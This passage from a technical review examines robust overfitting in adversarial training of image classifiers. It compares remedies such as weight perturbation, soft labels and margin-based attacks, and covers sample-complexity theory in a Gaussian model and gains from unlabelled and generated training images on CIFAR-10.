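Flatness alone does not make a model robust. Among the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest minimum but not the highest test robustness, because it also left training robustness low. Increasing $\gamma$ to 0.02 flattened the surface further but made the model less robust. Sharpness also seems more a description of overfitting than a cause, since it doesn't explain why the loss surface sharpens. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly notes that weight perturbation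 suppresses robust overfitting, but that a deeper understanding of why is largely missing.

Weight averaging, a related technique, tests the model using a running average of its weights. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that it raises the robust accuracy of Wide ResNets but does not stop the decline late in training. At each step, their new average combined 99.9% of the old average with 0.1% of the current weights. With their batch size, this average mostly reflects the last ten or so epochs, so it gradually loses the weights from the best part of the run.

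Averaging worked much better with CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another. CutMix alone stopped accuracy from declining late in training, but its best accuracy was about the same as that of standard training, consistent with the earlier finding that augmentation did not beat early stopping. When both used averaging, CutMix scored 3.06 points higher than standard cropping. The best CutMix model reached 60.07% without external data, almost three points above the previous record for that setting. Rebuffi and colleagues explain the combination as a kind of ensemble, in which CutMix produces versions of the network that are similarly accurate but differ in their predictions on individual images, and averaging combines them.

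### Losing features that classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that a model first learns cross-class features, which are shared by several classes, during adversarial training and later stops using them, which makes it less robust. For example, wheels help the model rule out a frog, even though they don't distinguish a car from a truck.

They measured this with the network's last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. For each class, they recorded how much each feature contributed to the score on attacked test images, then compared the resulting vectors between classes. Two classes with similar vectors rely on many of the same features. Similarity rose from epoch 70 to the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had fallen sharply by epoch 200. In one example, the best checkpoint used the whole car, including the wheels, while the last checkpoint relied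 on the roof alone and misclassified the attacked image.

The proposed mechanism is that hard labels eventually push the network away from features shared between classes. A wheel, for example, raises the score for "truck" as well as for "car", and with a hard label of "car", any probability given to "truck" adds to the loss. Early in training, this penalty is small compared with the benefit of using wheels. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features found only in cars. Soft labels remove much of the penalty because they allow some probability for similar classes. Wei and colleagues found little difference in feature sharing between the best and last checkpoints of models trained with distillation.

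This account describes concretely what the model loses, but the evidence for it is mainly a correlation over training. Soft labels change too many things at once to show that losing shared features causes the decline in robustness. Wei and colleagues also accept that the network memorises training images during the same period, which may explain some of the decline.

### A training loss that does not match the error

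*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) attributes this overfitting to the training objective. The trainer and the attack both use cross-entropy as a stand-in for classification error. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the trainer can keep the error small by making cross-entropy small. But the attack tries to increase the error, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that.

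Suppose an attack on a ten-class model can produce either of two outputs:

| | Correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
| Output B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

Maximising cross-entropy selects A and misses the adversarial example. Robey and colleagues instead maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model scores that wrong class higher. Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), maximises the margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Training still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed examples, so the attack and training have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

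BETA is a good attack, coming within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models when run for 30 steps. Training with it nearly eliminated the late decline in robust accuracy. With ten-step attacks, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 45.22% at the best checkpoint to 45.00% at the last, compared with a fall from 45.91% to 39.45% for standard PGD training. BETA's best checkpoint was no better than PGD's, however. A 20-step version reached 49.20%, but it used twice as many attack steps as the PGD baseline. BETA also takes much more computation, since ten classes require nine attacks per image. Counted in forward passes as before, ten-step BETA training takes roughly 183 per image, about eight times as many as PGD training.

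The last PGD-trained checkpoint scored 42.62% under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. This is puzzling because APGD should be a stronger attack than ordinary 40-step PGD, yet the checkpoint scored higher under APGD. Under APGD, standard training also lost only 1.74 points late in the run, so BETA had much less of a decline to remove.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong loss for the attack. The choice of loss may contribute, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cause robust overfitting by itself. The same loss is used from the first epoch, but the decline in robust test accuracy usually starts after the learning rate drops. Soft labels, weight perturbation and 500,000 synthetic images also each remove most or all of the decline without switching to a margin attack.

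### What the remedies achieve without more data

The table compares each of the main remedies with standard adversarial training in the same study. The studies used different attacks, so results can only be compared within a row.

| Remedy | Attack | Standard: best → last | With remedy: best → last | Change in best (points) | Late drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss scaling on small-loss images (Yu and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 47.99 → 42.08 | 28.12 → 26.93 | −19.87 | 5.91 → 1.19 |
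| Weight perturbation on small-loss images (Yu and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 47.99 → 42.08 | 50.70 → 50.32 | +2.71 | 5.91 → 0.38 |
| Adjusted soft labels (Dong and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 47.35 → 41.42 | 49.05 → 48.80 | +1.70 | 5.93 → 0.25 |
| AWP (Wu and colleagues) | PGD, 20 steps | 52.79 → 44.44 | 55.39 → 54.73 | +2.60 | 8.35 → 0.66 |
| BETA, 10 steps (Robey and colleagues) | PGD, 40 steps | 45.91 → 39.45 | 45.22 → 45.00 | −0.69 | 6.46 → 0.22 |

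Every remedy removes most of the late drop, but none improves the best checkpoint by as much as three points, and loss scaling makes it much worse. A small late drop is therefore poor evidence that a model is more robust.

Most of the explanations are compatible because they describe different aspects of the same process. Memorisation concerns which images the network fits late in training, label noise is a possible reason why fitting them does harm, sharpness describes the resulting weights, and cross-class features are what the network stops using. The remedies overlap too. Yu and colleagues' better method is weight perturbation aimed at small-loss images, and an uncertain teacher provides soft labels.

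The explanations differ on some testable points. If wrong labels were the main cause, BETA should not remove the decline, since it leaves the labels unchanged and pushes images at least as hard towards other classes. If the attack's loss were the main cause, ordinary training on a fixed set of perturbed images should not overfit, unless the overfitting came from how the attack chose those images. Repeating the fixed-set experiment with images made by BETA would help separate these two explanations. Lee and Chung's theory implies that removing the unlearnable images should prevent the decline, whereas Yu and colleagues' results point to a broader group of images that become easy late in training.

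None of these explanations implies that more data is the only cure for the late decline, and four of the five remedies in the table reduce it to under one point using the original 50,000 images. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that adversarial training already takes a lot of computation, and that enlarging the training set makes it impractical for larger datasets. The benefits of data and regularisation also partly overlap. With Wide ResNets, AWP raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17% without extra images, but it raised the accuracy of a similar method that already used additional photographs only from 59.53% to 60.05%.

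More data brings gains that these remedies do not match. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a Wide ResNet trained with 20 million synthetic images scored more than nine points higher than the best early-stopped model trained without them for the same number of epochs. The comparison model was already stopped early, so preventing the late decline cannot account for any of that gain. A pre-processor that only keeps robust accuracy from falling late in training would therefore replace early stopping but would not reduce the need for data.

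## Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, offer a statistical explanation for why extra images help adversarial training so much. They describe a simple classification problem in which one training example is enough for high clean accuracy, and prove that robust accuracy on the same problem needs many more examples with any learning algorithm.

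### The Gaussian model

In this model an "image" $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One class is centred at an unknown mean vector $\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. Each image is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every number:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The parameter $\sigma$ controls how much the classes overlap. The attacker can change each number in the input by at most $\epsilon$.

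When $\sigma$ is well above 1, any single number says little about the label, but a classifier can combine all $d$ of them. A linear classifier does this with a weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$ and predicts the class from its sign. The simplest way to learn the weights is to flip the sign of every example from the −1 class and take the average:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove three results about this model. Here $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $d$ and differs between results.

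- **Clean accuracy.** If $\sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$, the averaging classifier trained on one example has a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- **Enough examples for robust accuracy.** At similar noise levels, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1% if $n \ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$, for perturbation limits between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. Below that range, one example is still enough.
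- **Too few examples for robust accuracy.** If $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ and $n \le c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$.

The second and third results differ only by constants and a factor of $\log d$, so the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. An error of one half is as bad as ignoring the image, because a classifier that always answers +1 is perfectly robust on one class and always wrong on the other.

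### A worked example

Suppose $d$ = 10,000, the entries of $\theta$ are 1 or −1, $\sigma$ = 5 and $\epsilon$ = 0.5. The two class centres then differ by 2 in every coordinate. The attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.5, which is a quarter of that distance and a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

The best attack on a linear classifier moves every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction that hurts most given the sign of its weight. This lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, the $\ell_1$ norm $\|w\|_1$. The average score left after the attack is the robust margin:

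$$\text{robust margin} = \langle w, \theta\rangle - \epsilon\,\|w\|_1.$$

With one training example, each weight is the true value plus noise of standard deviation 5. The calculation then runs as follows.

1. The noise in the weights mostly cancels in $\langle w,\theta\rangle$, which is about 10,000.
2. A new image adds its own noise to the score, with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2 = 5\sqrt{10{,}000\times(1+25)} \approx 2{,}550$. A clean score of 10,000 is 3.9 standard deviations above zero, for a clean error of about 0.004%.
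3. The average absolute value of a weight is 4.07, because noise makes most weights much larger than 1. The $\ell_1$ norm is therefore about 40,690, and the attack lowers the score by half of that, 20,345.
4. The robust margin is 10,000 − 20,345 = −10,345, which is 4.1 standard deviations below zero. Nearly every attacked image gets the wrong label.

The noise in each weight is $5/\sqrt n$, so it shrinks as the number of examples grows, and the $\ell_1$ norm falls with it. The table gives typical values, which vary somewhat between training sets.

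| Training examples | $\ell_1$ norm of $w$ | Robust margin | Standard deviation of the score | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,690 | −10,345 | 2,550 | 0.004% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 21,520 | −760 | 1,350 | near 0 | 71% |
| 10 | 15,060 | 2,470 | 940 | near 0 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 11,670 | 4,165 | 710 | near 0 | near 0 |

A classifier that used $\theta$ itself as its weights would have a robust margin of 5,000, ten standard deviations above zero. So a very robust classifier exists for this problem, and the averaging classifier fails with one example only because its estimate of $\theta$ is not accurate enough.

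The attack is much smaller than the noise, but it succeeds because the attacker chooses the direction of every change so that the changes all move the score the same way. Their total effect therefore grows with $d$. Random noise in 10,000 numbers mostly cancels, so its effect on the score grows only with $\sqrt d$.

The formula $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ follows from the same arithmetic. With few examples the weights are mostly noise, and $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The robust margin then turns positive at around $n = 0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is 4 here. For one example to give good clean accuracy, the clean score $d$ has to be several times its standard deviation, which is roughly $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, so $\sigma^2$ can be at most a fraction of $\sqrt d$. When $\sigma^2$ is at that limit, the threshold for $n$ is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

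This example shows only how the averaging classifier behaves. At this dimension, the explicit version of the second theorem requires noise of at most 0.31 and a perturbation limit of at most 0.25, and the example exceeds both. The explicit lower bound is also less than one example. Another algorithm might do better with a single example.

### Why no algorithm escapes the lower bound

The proof of the third result draws each entry of $\theta$ from a standard Gaussian and then determines what any learner could know about $\theta$ after seeing $n$ examples.

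1. Given the examples, the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ is again Gaussian. Its centre is $m = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the average of the sign-flipped examples. With few examples, $m$ is close to zero.
2. To anyone who has seen only those examples, a new image from the +1 class follows a Gaussian centred at $m$, and one from the −1 class follows a Gaussian of the same shape centred at $-m$.
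3. If no entry of $m$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every +1 image and add it to every −1 image. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred at the origin.
4. A classifier cannot separate two identical distributions. Whatever share of these images it labels +1, its errors on the two classes average to one half.

What remains is to check when every entry of $m$ is that small. The entries have standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ Gaussian values is very unlikely to exceed $2\sqrt{2\log d}$ standard deviations. The attack therefore works with probability at least $1-1/d$ whenever

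$$n \le \frac{\epsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}.$$

Setting $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$ gives the theorem.

The proof makes no assumption about the classifier and places no limit on computing power, so it covers deep networks as well as linear classifiers. The attacker does not need to see the classifier, because $m$ depends only on the training examples. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on every image and against every learner trained on those examples. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with transferability, the common observation that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

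### Experiments with smaller training sets

To see whether real images behave similarly, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on nested, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained with PGD at several perturbation limits and tested with 20-step PGD at limits of up to 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for SVHN. For each training-set size and test limit, they reported the best accuracy across all training limits and network sizes, because they wanted to study the dataset rather than one model.

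On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. It can never take fewer, because an image that a model classifies correctly under attack is also one that it classifies correctly without an attack. The informative result is therefore the size of the difference, which is clearest on SVHN because that dataset has a large reserve of extra images. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

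CIFAR-10 is too small for that comparison. No method at the time exceeded 50% robust accuracy on it, so nobody could say how many images would be needed to reach 80%. Schmidt and colleagues instead point to the gap between training and test accuracy. Their Wide ResNet fitted the training set completely, even under attack, but on test images its clean accuracy was 87% and its robust accuracy only 47%. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to the robust accuracy on the training set.

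The 47% figure probably overstates the shortage of data, because it comes from a network trained until it fitted all its training data. Early stopping recovers about eight points on CIFAR-10, which would still leave robust accuracy about 30 points below clean accuracy.

The experiments also cannot test whether the number of images needed grows with $\sqrt d$, because the three datasets differ in content, colour, size and perturbation limit. The 20-step PGD attack is also a weaker test than AutoAttack.

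### What dimension has to do with it

The $\sqrt d$ in the theorem appears because the noise $\sigma$ is allowed to grow with the dimension, up to the level at which one example still gives good clean accuracy. Before that final substitution, the lower bound is $\epsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$, which does not grow with $d$ when $\sigma$ is fixed. The theorem therefore does not show that larger images need more data, for example that 224 by 224 colour images need seven times as many examples as CIFAR-10 images because they have 49 times as many values. A high dimension matters in this model because it lets a classifier reach high clean accuracy from very many, very noisy features, all of which an attacker can change at once.

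Enlarging a photograph does not add independent noisy features, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 57 papers on how data affects robustness, describes an experiment that enlarged MNIST images to the dimension of CIFAR-10 images. Classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were still more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10.

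Other theoretical results in the survey make the effect of dimension depend on something else about the problem:

- Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied linear classifiers and found that the extra data needed for robustness grows in proportion to the dimension when the perturbation limit is similar to the distance between the classes. When the classes are much further apart than that, there is no extra requirement.
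- Dan and colleagues measured the difficulty of a Gaussian problem by its signal-to-noise ratio after the worst perturbation. This is never higher than the ordinary ratio, so robust learning never needs fewer examples, but how many more it needs depends on how much signal the attack removes.
- Yin and colleagues showed that the gap between robust training and test performance need not depend on the dimension if training limits the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. The worked example suggests why, since an attack on a linear classifier can change the score by at most $\epsilon$ times that norm.
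- Cullina and colleagues derived an upper limit on the number of examples that linear classifiers need for any data distribution, and it is the same with and without an attacker. This does not contradict the Gaussian model, where clean learning needs far fewer examples than such a worst-case limit allows.

Class separation is the condition most relevant to photographs. To a human viewer, the CIFAR-10 classes are well separated at the usual perturbation limit. Distance in pixel values is not enough, however, because the results on separation are for linear classifiers, which do poorly on CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

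### When more data makes things worse

More training data can also worsen an adversarially trained model's performance on clean inputs, at least in theory. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min et al., 2020) compares the clean test loss of a robust model with that of a standard one trained on the same examples. The analysis uses Gaussian classes like those above, a cap on the size of each weight, and the linear loss $-y\langle w,x\rangle$, which rewards a larger score without limit instead of counting errors.

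Suppose every entry of the mean vector equals $\mu$ and the attacker can move an image by up to $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon > \mu$, the gap between the two models grows with every additional example. If $\epsilon < \mu$, the gap grows at first and then shrinks to zero. It can grow for a long time when $\epsilon$ is close to $\mu$. With $\sigma = 2\mu$ and $\epsilon = 0.9\mu$, it grows until at least the 18th example.

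The gap can grow even while the robust model improves, if the ordinary model improves faster. So Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, examined the robust model's clean loss directly, and they describe three regimes. More data always lowers the loss when the attacker is weak, but eventually raises it when the attacker is strong ($\epsilon$ at or above $\mu$). When $\epsilon$ is slightly below $\mu$, the loss falls, rises and falls again as the number of examples grows, a pattern called double descent.

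The theorem behind this middle regime appears to contain an algebra error. Both papers use a formula for the robust weights that reverses the sign of a weight whenever its training average is smaller than $\epsilon$, but setting the weight to zero gives a lower worst-case training loss. For example, with a training average of 0.5, $\epsilon$ = 1 and weights allowed between −1 and 1, a weight of −1 gives a loss of 1.5, while a weight of 0 gives 0. Once the formula uses zero in these cases, the clean loss falls steadily for every $\epsilon$ below $\mu$, and the double descent disappears. The growing gap for $\epsilon > \mu$ remains, though it levels off at half the stated value.

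More data also did harm in some simulations by Min and colleagues that do not rely on this formula. In a one-dimensional problem scored by counting errors, with $\mu = \sigma = 1$, clean error rose and then fell as training data grew, for $\epsilon$ between 0.7 and 1.0. For a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) with two features, each with a signal of 1, clean loss increased with more data at $\epsilon$ = 0.7. More data can therefore do harm even when the attacker is no stronger than the signal.

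A second model from the same paper shows the mechanism more directly. Points come in pairs, one from each class, a distance $2\mu$ apart, and the classifier's boundary can be at a different height for each pair. Suppose training includes only the upper point of a pair. The boundary must be at least $\epsilon$ below that point to protect it against every perturbation up to $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is greater than $2\mu$, the boundary is also below the other point, so the classifier gets that point wrong. Each newly seen pair adds another such error, so clean error rises with the size of the training set.

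An attacker that strong can move an input past a clean example of the opposite class. Robust classification is then impossible with any amount of data, and protecting one class necessarily harms the other. The usual limits on attack strength in image benchmarks are meant to prevent this. Both papers also measure clean loss instead of robust accuracy, and their experiments use small simulated problems. Their results support reporting clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy when adding data, but give little reason to expect that more photographs would make a CIFAR-10 model less robust.

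### The law of robustness

The number of examples also affects how large a network needs to be. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes, so a small $L$ limits how much a small perturbation can change the output. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, a network that perfectly fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to keep $L$ bounded, for a broad family of data distributions. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, that is about 154 million parameters, ignoring constant factors.

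In terms of sample complexity, more examples help because they give a learner more information. But under Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, they also make it harder for a network of fixed size to fit all of them smoothly. The law applies only to the training set. A network can fit its training images smoothly and still fail on new ones, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust test error as an open problem.

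More and colleagues worked on this connection in 2026. The earlier result, that fitting noisy labels perfectly forces a gap between robust training and test loss, also has a version for functions that fit the labels only partly. If the clean training loss is $\hat R$, the noise in the labels has variance $s^2$ and the perturbation limit is $\rho$, the gap is at least

$$s^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2.$$

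A class of functions can only have a gap this large if it is flexible enough, and the flexibility of functions with a limited rate of change depends on $L$, so $L$ must be at least some minimum value. When More and colleagues considered all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, this minimum was of order $n^{1/d}$, as in an earlier version of the law without an attacker. When they considered only functions with a small robust loss, which are closer to what training produces, the minimum also depended on the perturbation limit and shrank as the limit grew.

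These bounds hardly constrain image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 50,000 to the power 1/3,072, or 1.004, and 300 million images would raise it only to 1.006. The version for functions with small robust loss requires $n^{-1/d}$ to be small, but for CIFAR-10 it is 0.996, and reducing it to 0.5 would take $2^{3072}$ images. The theory also uses squared loss, whereas adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy, and it includes no experiments. Its main contribution is relating two meanings of robustness that researchers had studied separately.

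### From the Gaussian model to photographs

In the Gaussian model, a training set can be large enough for excellent clean accuracy and still contain too little information for robust accuracy. Adversarial examples are therefore not necessarily a defect of neural networks. Schmidt and colleagues add that any problem that contains the Gaussian one as a special case is at least as hard, but nobody has shown that classifying photographs is such a problem.

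The theorems also don't establish how many photographs are enough. With $d$ = 3,072, $\epsilon$ = 0.25 and $\sigma = d^{1/4}$, the explicit lower bound is about 0.05 examples. The explicit upper bound, which assumes much less noise, is 222 examples. Neither is a useful estimate for a dataset on which 50,000 images are too few. The theory describes how the requirement grows, but only for data with this structure.

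Schmidt and colleagues suggest two reasons the bound might not apply to real images. The noise in real images might be much smaller than the theorem assumes. Or an algorithm might work well for the values of $\theta$ that occur in reality and badly for most others, which would require some prior information about $\theta$. Convolutional networks already contain a little of this information, since they treat a pattern much the same wherever it appears in an image.

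The lower bound also applies to classifiers that pre-process their input, because a fixed transformation followed by a classifier is itself a classifier. In the Gaussian model, therefore, no filter or rounding rule can bring the number of examples needed below the bound. A denoiser trained on the same $n$ examples can't either, because its training is part of the learning algorithm. A pre-processor could help in this model only by bringing in outside information about $\theta$, for example from other data. Pre-processing can help with other data distributions, as in a second model with binary features, where thresholding removes the attack altogether.

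For the same reason, synthetic images from a generator trained only on the original examples cannot overcome the bound. Yet on CIFAR-10, synthetic images have raised robust accuracy by more than nine points. Where the generator was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs, those photographs must have contained more usable information than ordinary adversarial training extracted. A pre-processor might therefore improve robustness on CIFAR-10 without outside information, by helping the classifier make better use of its training images.

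## How much data adversarial training uses, and what more data buys

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 55% to 74%, mainly by giving adversarial training more images. They first added real, unlabeled photographs, then images from generators trained only on CIFAR-10, and finally images from better generators, with far more computation.

### Real photographs without labels

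Labels are the expensive part of a training set, but two groups found in 2019 that robust training needs few extra ones. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is already about 96% accurate on clean images, so it can label new photographs. Adversarial training then teaches another model to keep the same answer when each photograph is changed slightly.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call this robust self-training:

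1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

Adding 500,000 photographs from the Tiny Images collection raised robust accuracy from 55.4% for TRADES alone to 62.5%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The robust accuracy figures come from PGD-type attacks, and AutoAttack, which appeared a year later, would probably give lower ones. Ordinary training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

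SVHN's large set of extra images is labeled, which allowed a direct test of how much the labels contribute. With the labels removed, the extra images still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the labels added at most one more point.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 32.5% with those images alone, 54.1% with 32,000 unlabelled images added, and 55.5% with all the labels. The unlabelled images provided about 94% of the gain achieved with all the labels (the paper reports over 95%). Adding Tiny Images photographs to the full training set raised accuracy under a stronger attack from 52.58% to 56.30%.

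Both groups also proved a version of this result in the Gaussian model of the previous section. One labelled example and on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. Training with labels takes the same order of examples, so the extra data needed for robustness can be unlabelled. But Carmon and colleagues show that if only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples is relevant to the task, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. When half the images are irrelevant, training needs twice as many relevant images and four times as many in total.

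With larger networks, extra photographs raised the best robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. But few tasks have such a ready supply of similar images, and the creators of Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because some of its images were offensive.

### Images from a generator trained on the same photographs

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the extra photographs with generated images. They used generators and an ordinary classifier trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, labeled the generated images with the classifier, and trained a robust model on a mixture of real and generated images. Adding one million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, raised the robust accuracy of a medium-sized Wide ResNet from 54.44% to 60.73%. With 100 million images and a larger network, robust accuracy reached 66.10%, slightly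 above the best result with extra real photographs.

This is odd because the generator was trained only on data that the classifier could also use. One experiment suggests that the generated images don't have to look real. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. Training on batches of 20% blurs and 80% photographs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, but using more than half blurs lowered it.

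They explain this with three conditions under which a classifier of unlimited capacity could learn as well from generated images as from the true distribution:

- the labelling classifier is right on every realistic image;
- the generator does not produce adversarial examples for that classifier;
- every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

None of these conditions requires the typical generated image to be realistic. But real networks have limited capacity and waste some of it on unrealistic images, so the generator should also be close to the true distribution. The first condition does not have to be met very strictly in practice. The medium-sized network still reached 58.15% with a labelling classifier that was only 74.47% accurate.

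The new images also have to differ from the old ones. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of several sources and used the features of a standard recognition network to find each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other new images. Ideally, each group would supply a third of the neighbours.

| Source of new images | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour among new images | Robust accuracy |
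|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blended training images) | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | not given |
| Gaussian blurs | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.73% |

Mixup produces near-copies of the training images, which may be why it helps adversarial training so little. Images generated by a diffusion model (DDPM) are as close to the unseen test images as to the training images.

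The generator and the labelling classifier both learn by ordinary training, which needs fewer examples than adversarial training, and they seem to pass on what they learned through new labelled images. The generator's design also adds assumptions about what images look like.

A generator can also bring in outside data, which accounted for most of the gain on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues trained a generator on TinyImageNet alone, and its images raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, with slightly different training settings. Whether a method needs "no extra data" therefore depends on what its generator was trained on. The CIFAR-10 results in this section come from generators trained only on CIFAR-10.

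### Better generators

Wang and colleagues kept an earlier training recipe almost unchanged but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. Their medium-sized network reached 63.35% with one million EDM images and 400 epochs. Gowal and colleagues had needed 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs to reach 63.38% with the same architecture, so better images reduced the number needed a hundredfold. Part of the gain came from selection, because Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the one million that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

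The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and zero means that the statistics match. When Wang and colleagues cut EDM from 20 sampling steps to 5, its FID worsened from 1.82 to 35.54 and robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%. However, FID does not always predict how useful images are. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM, but its images were less useful.

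The table tracks the records for large networks. It includes one result from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), which combined generated images with CutMix. The last presentation total comes directly from the paper, and the others are calculated from the number of epochs.

| Generated images | Presentations | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
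|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million, DDPM, with CutMix (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 40 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million, DDPM (Gowal and colleagues) | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 1 million, EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 20 million | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 50 million, EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million, three generators (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

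Clean accuracy also rose by more than eight points, so this is not one of the theoretical cases in which more data makes a robust model worse on clean inputs.

### Where extra images stop helping

With enough generated images, robust overfitting disappears, and the bottleneck moves elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, described earlier, the best robust accuracy rose more and more slowly as the number of generated images grew:

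| Generated images | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 63.35% |
| 5 million | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% |

The first 500,000 images added 8.4 points and the next 49.5 million added 1.8. But the end of the table is weak evidence about very large sets, because a run of 400 epochs trains the model on only 20 million images in all, less than one pass through 50 million. Training accuracy also fell as the set grew, which means the network could no longer fit all its training data. From there on, more images help mainly with a larger network and longer training.

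Other techniques also help less as training data grows. With a million EDM images, none of five more elaborate augmentations beat simple cropping and flipping, and CutMix lowered robust accuracy by half a point. A pre-processor that helps a model trained on 50,000 images might add nothing to a model trained on millions.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how model size, data and image quality trade off against each other. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on generated images at seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. Runs used 5 million to 100 million images, except at three of the quality levels, where the maximum was 30 million. Each run showed almost every image just once, so the number of unique images was nearly the same as the total number shown.

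They then fitted a formula for the test loss under attack. With $N$ parameters, $D$ training images and an FID of $F$, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\eta},$$

where the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results of the training runs.

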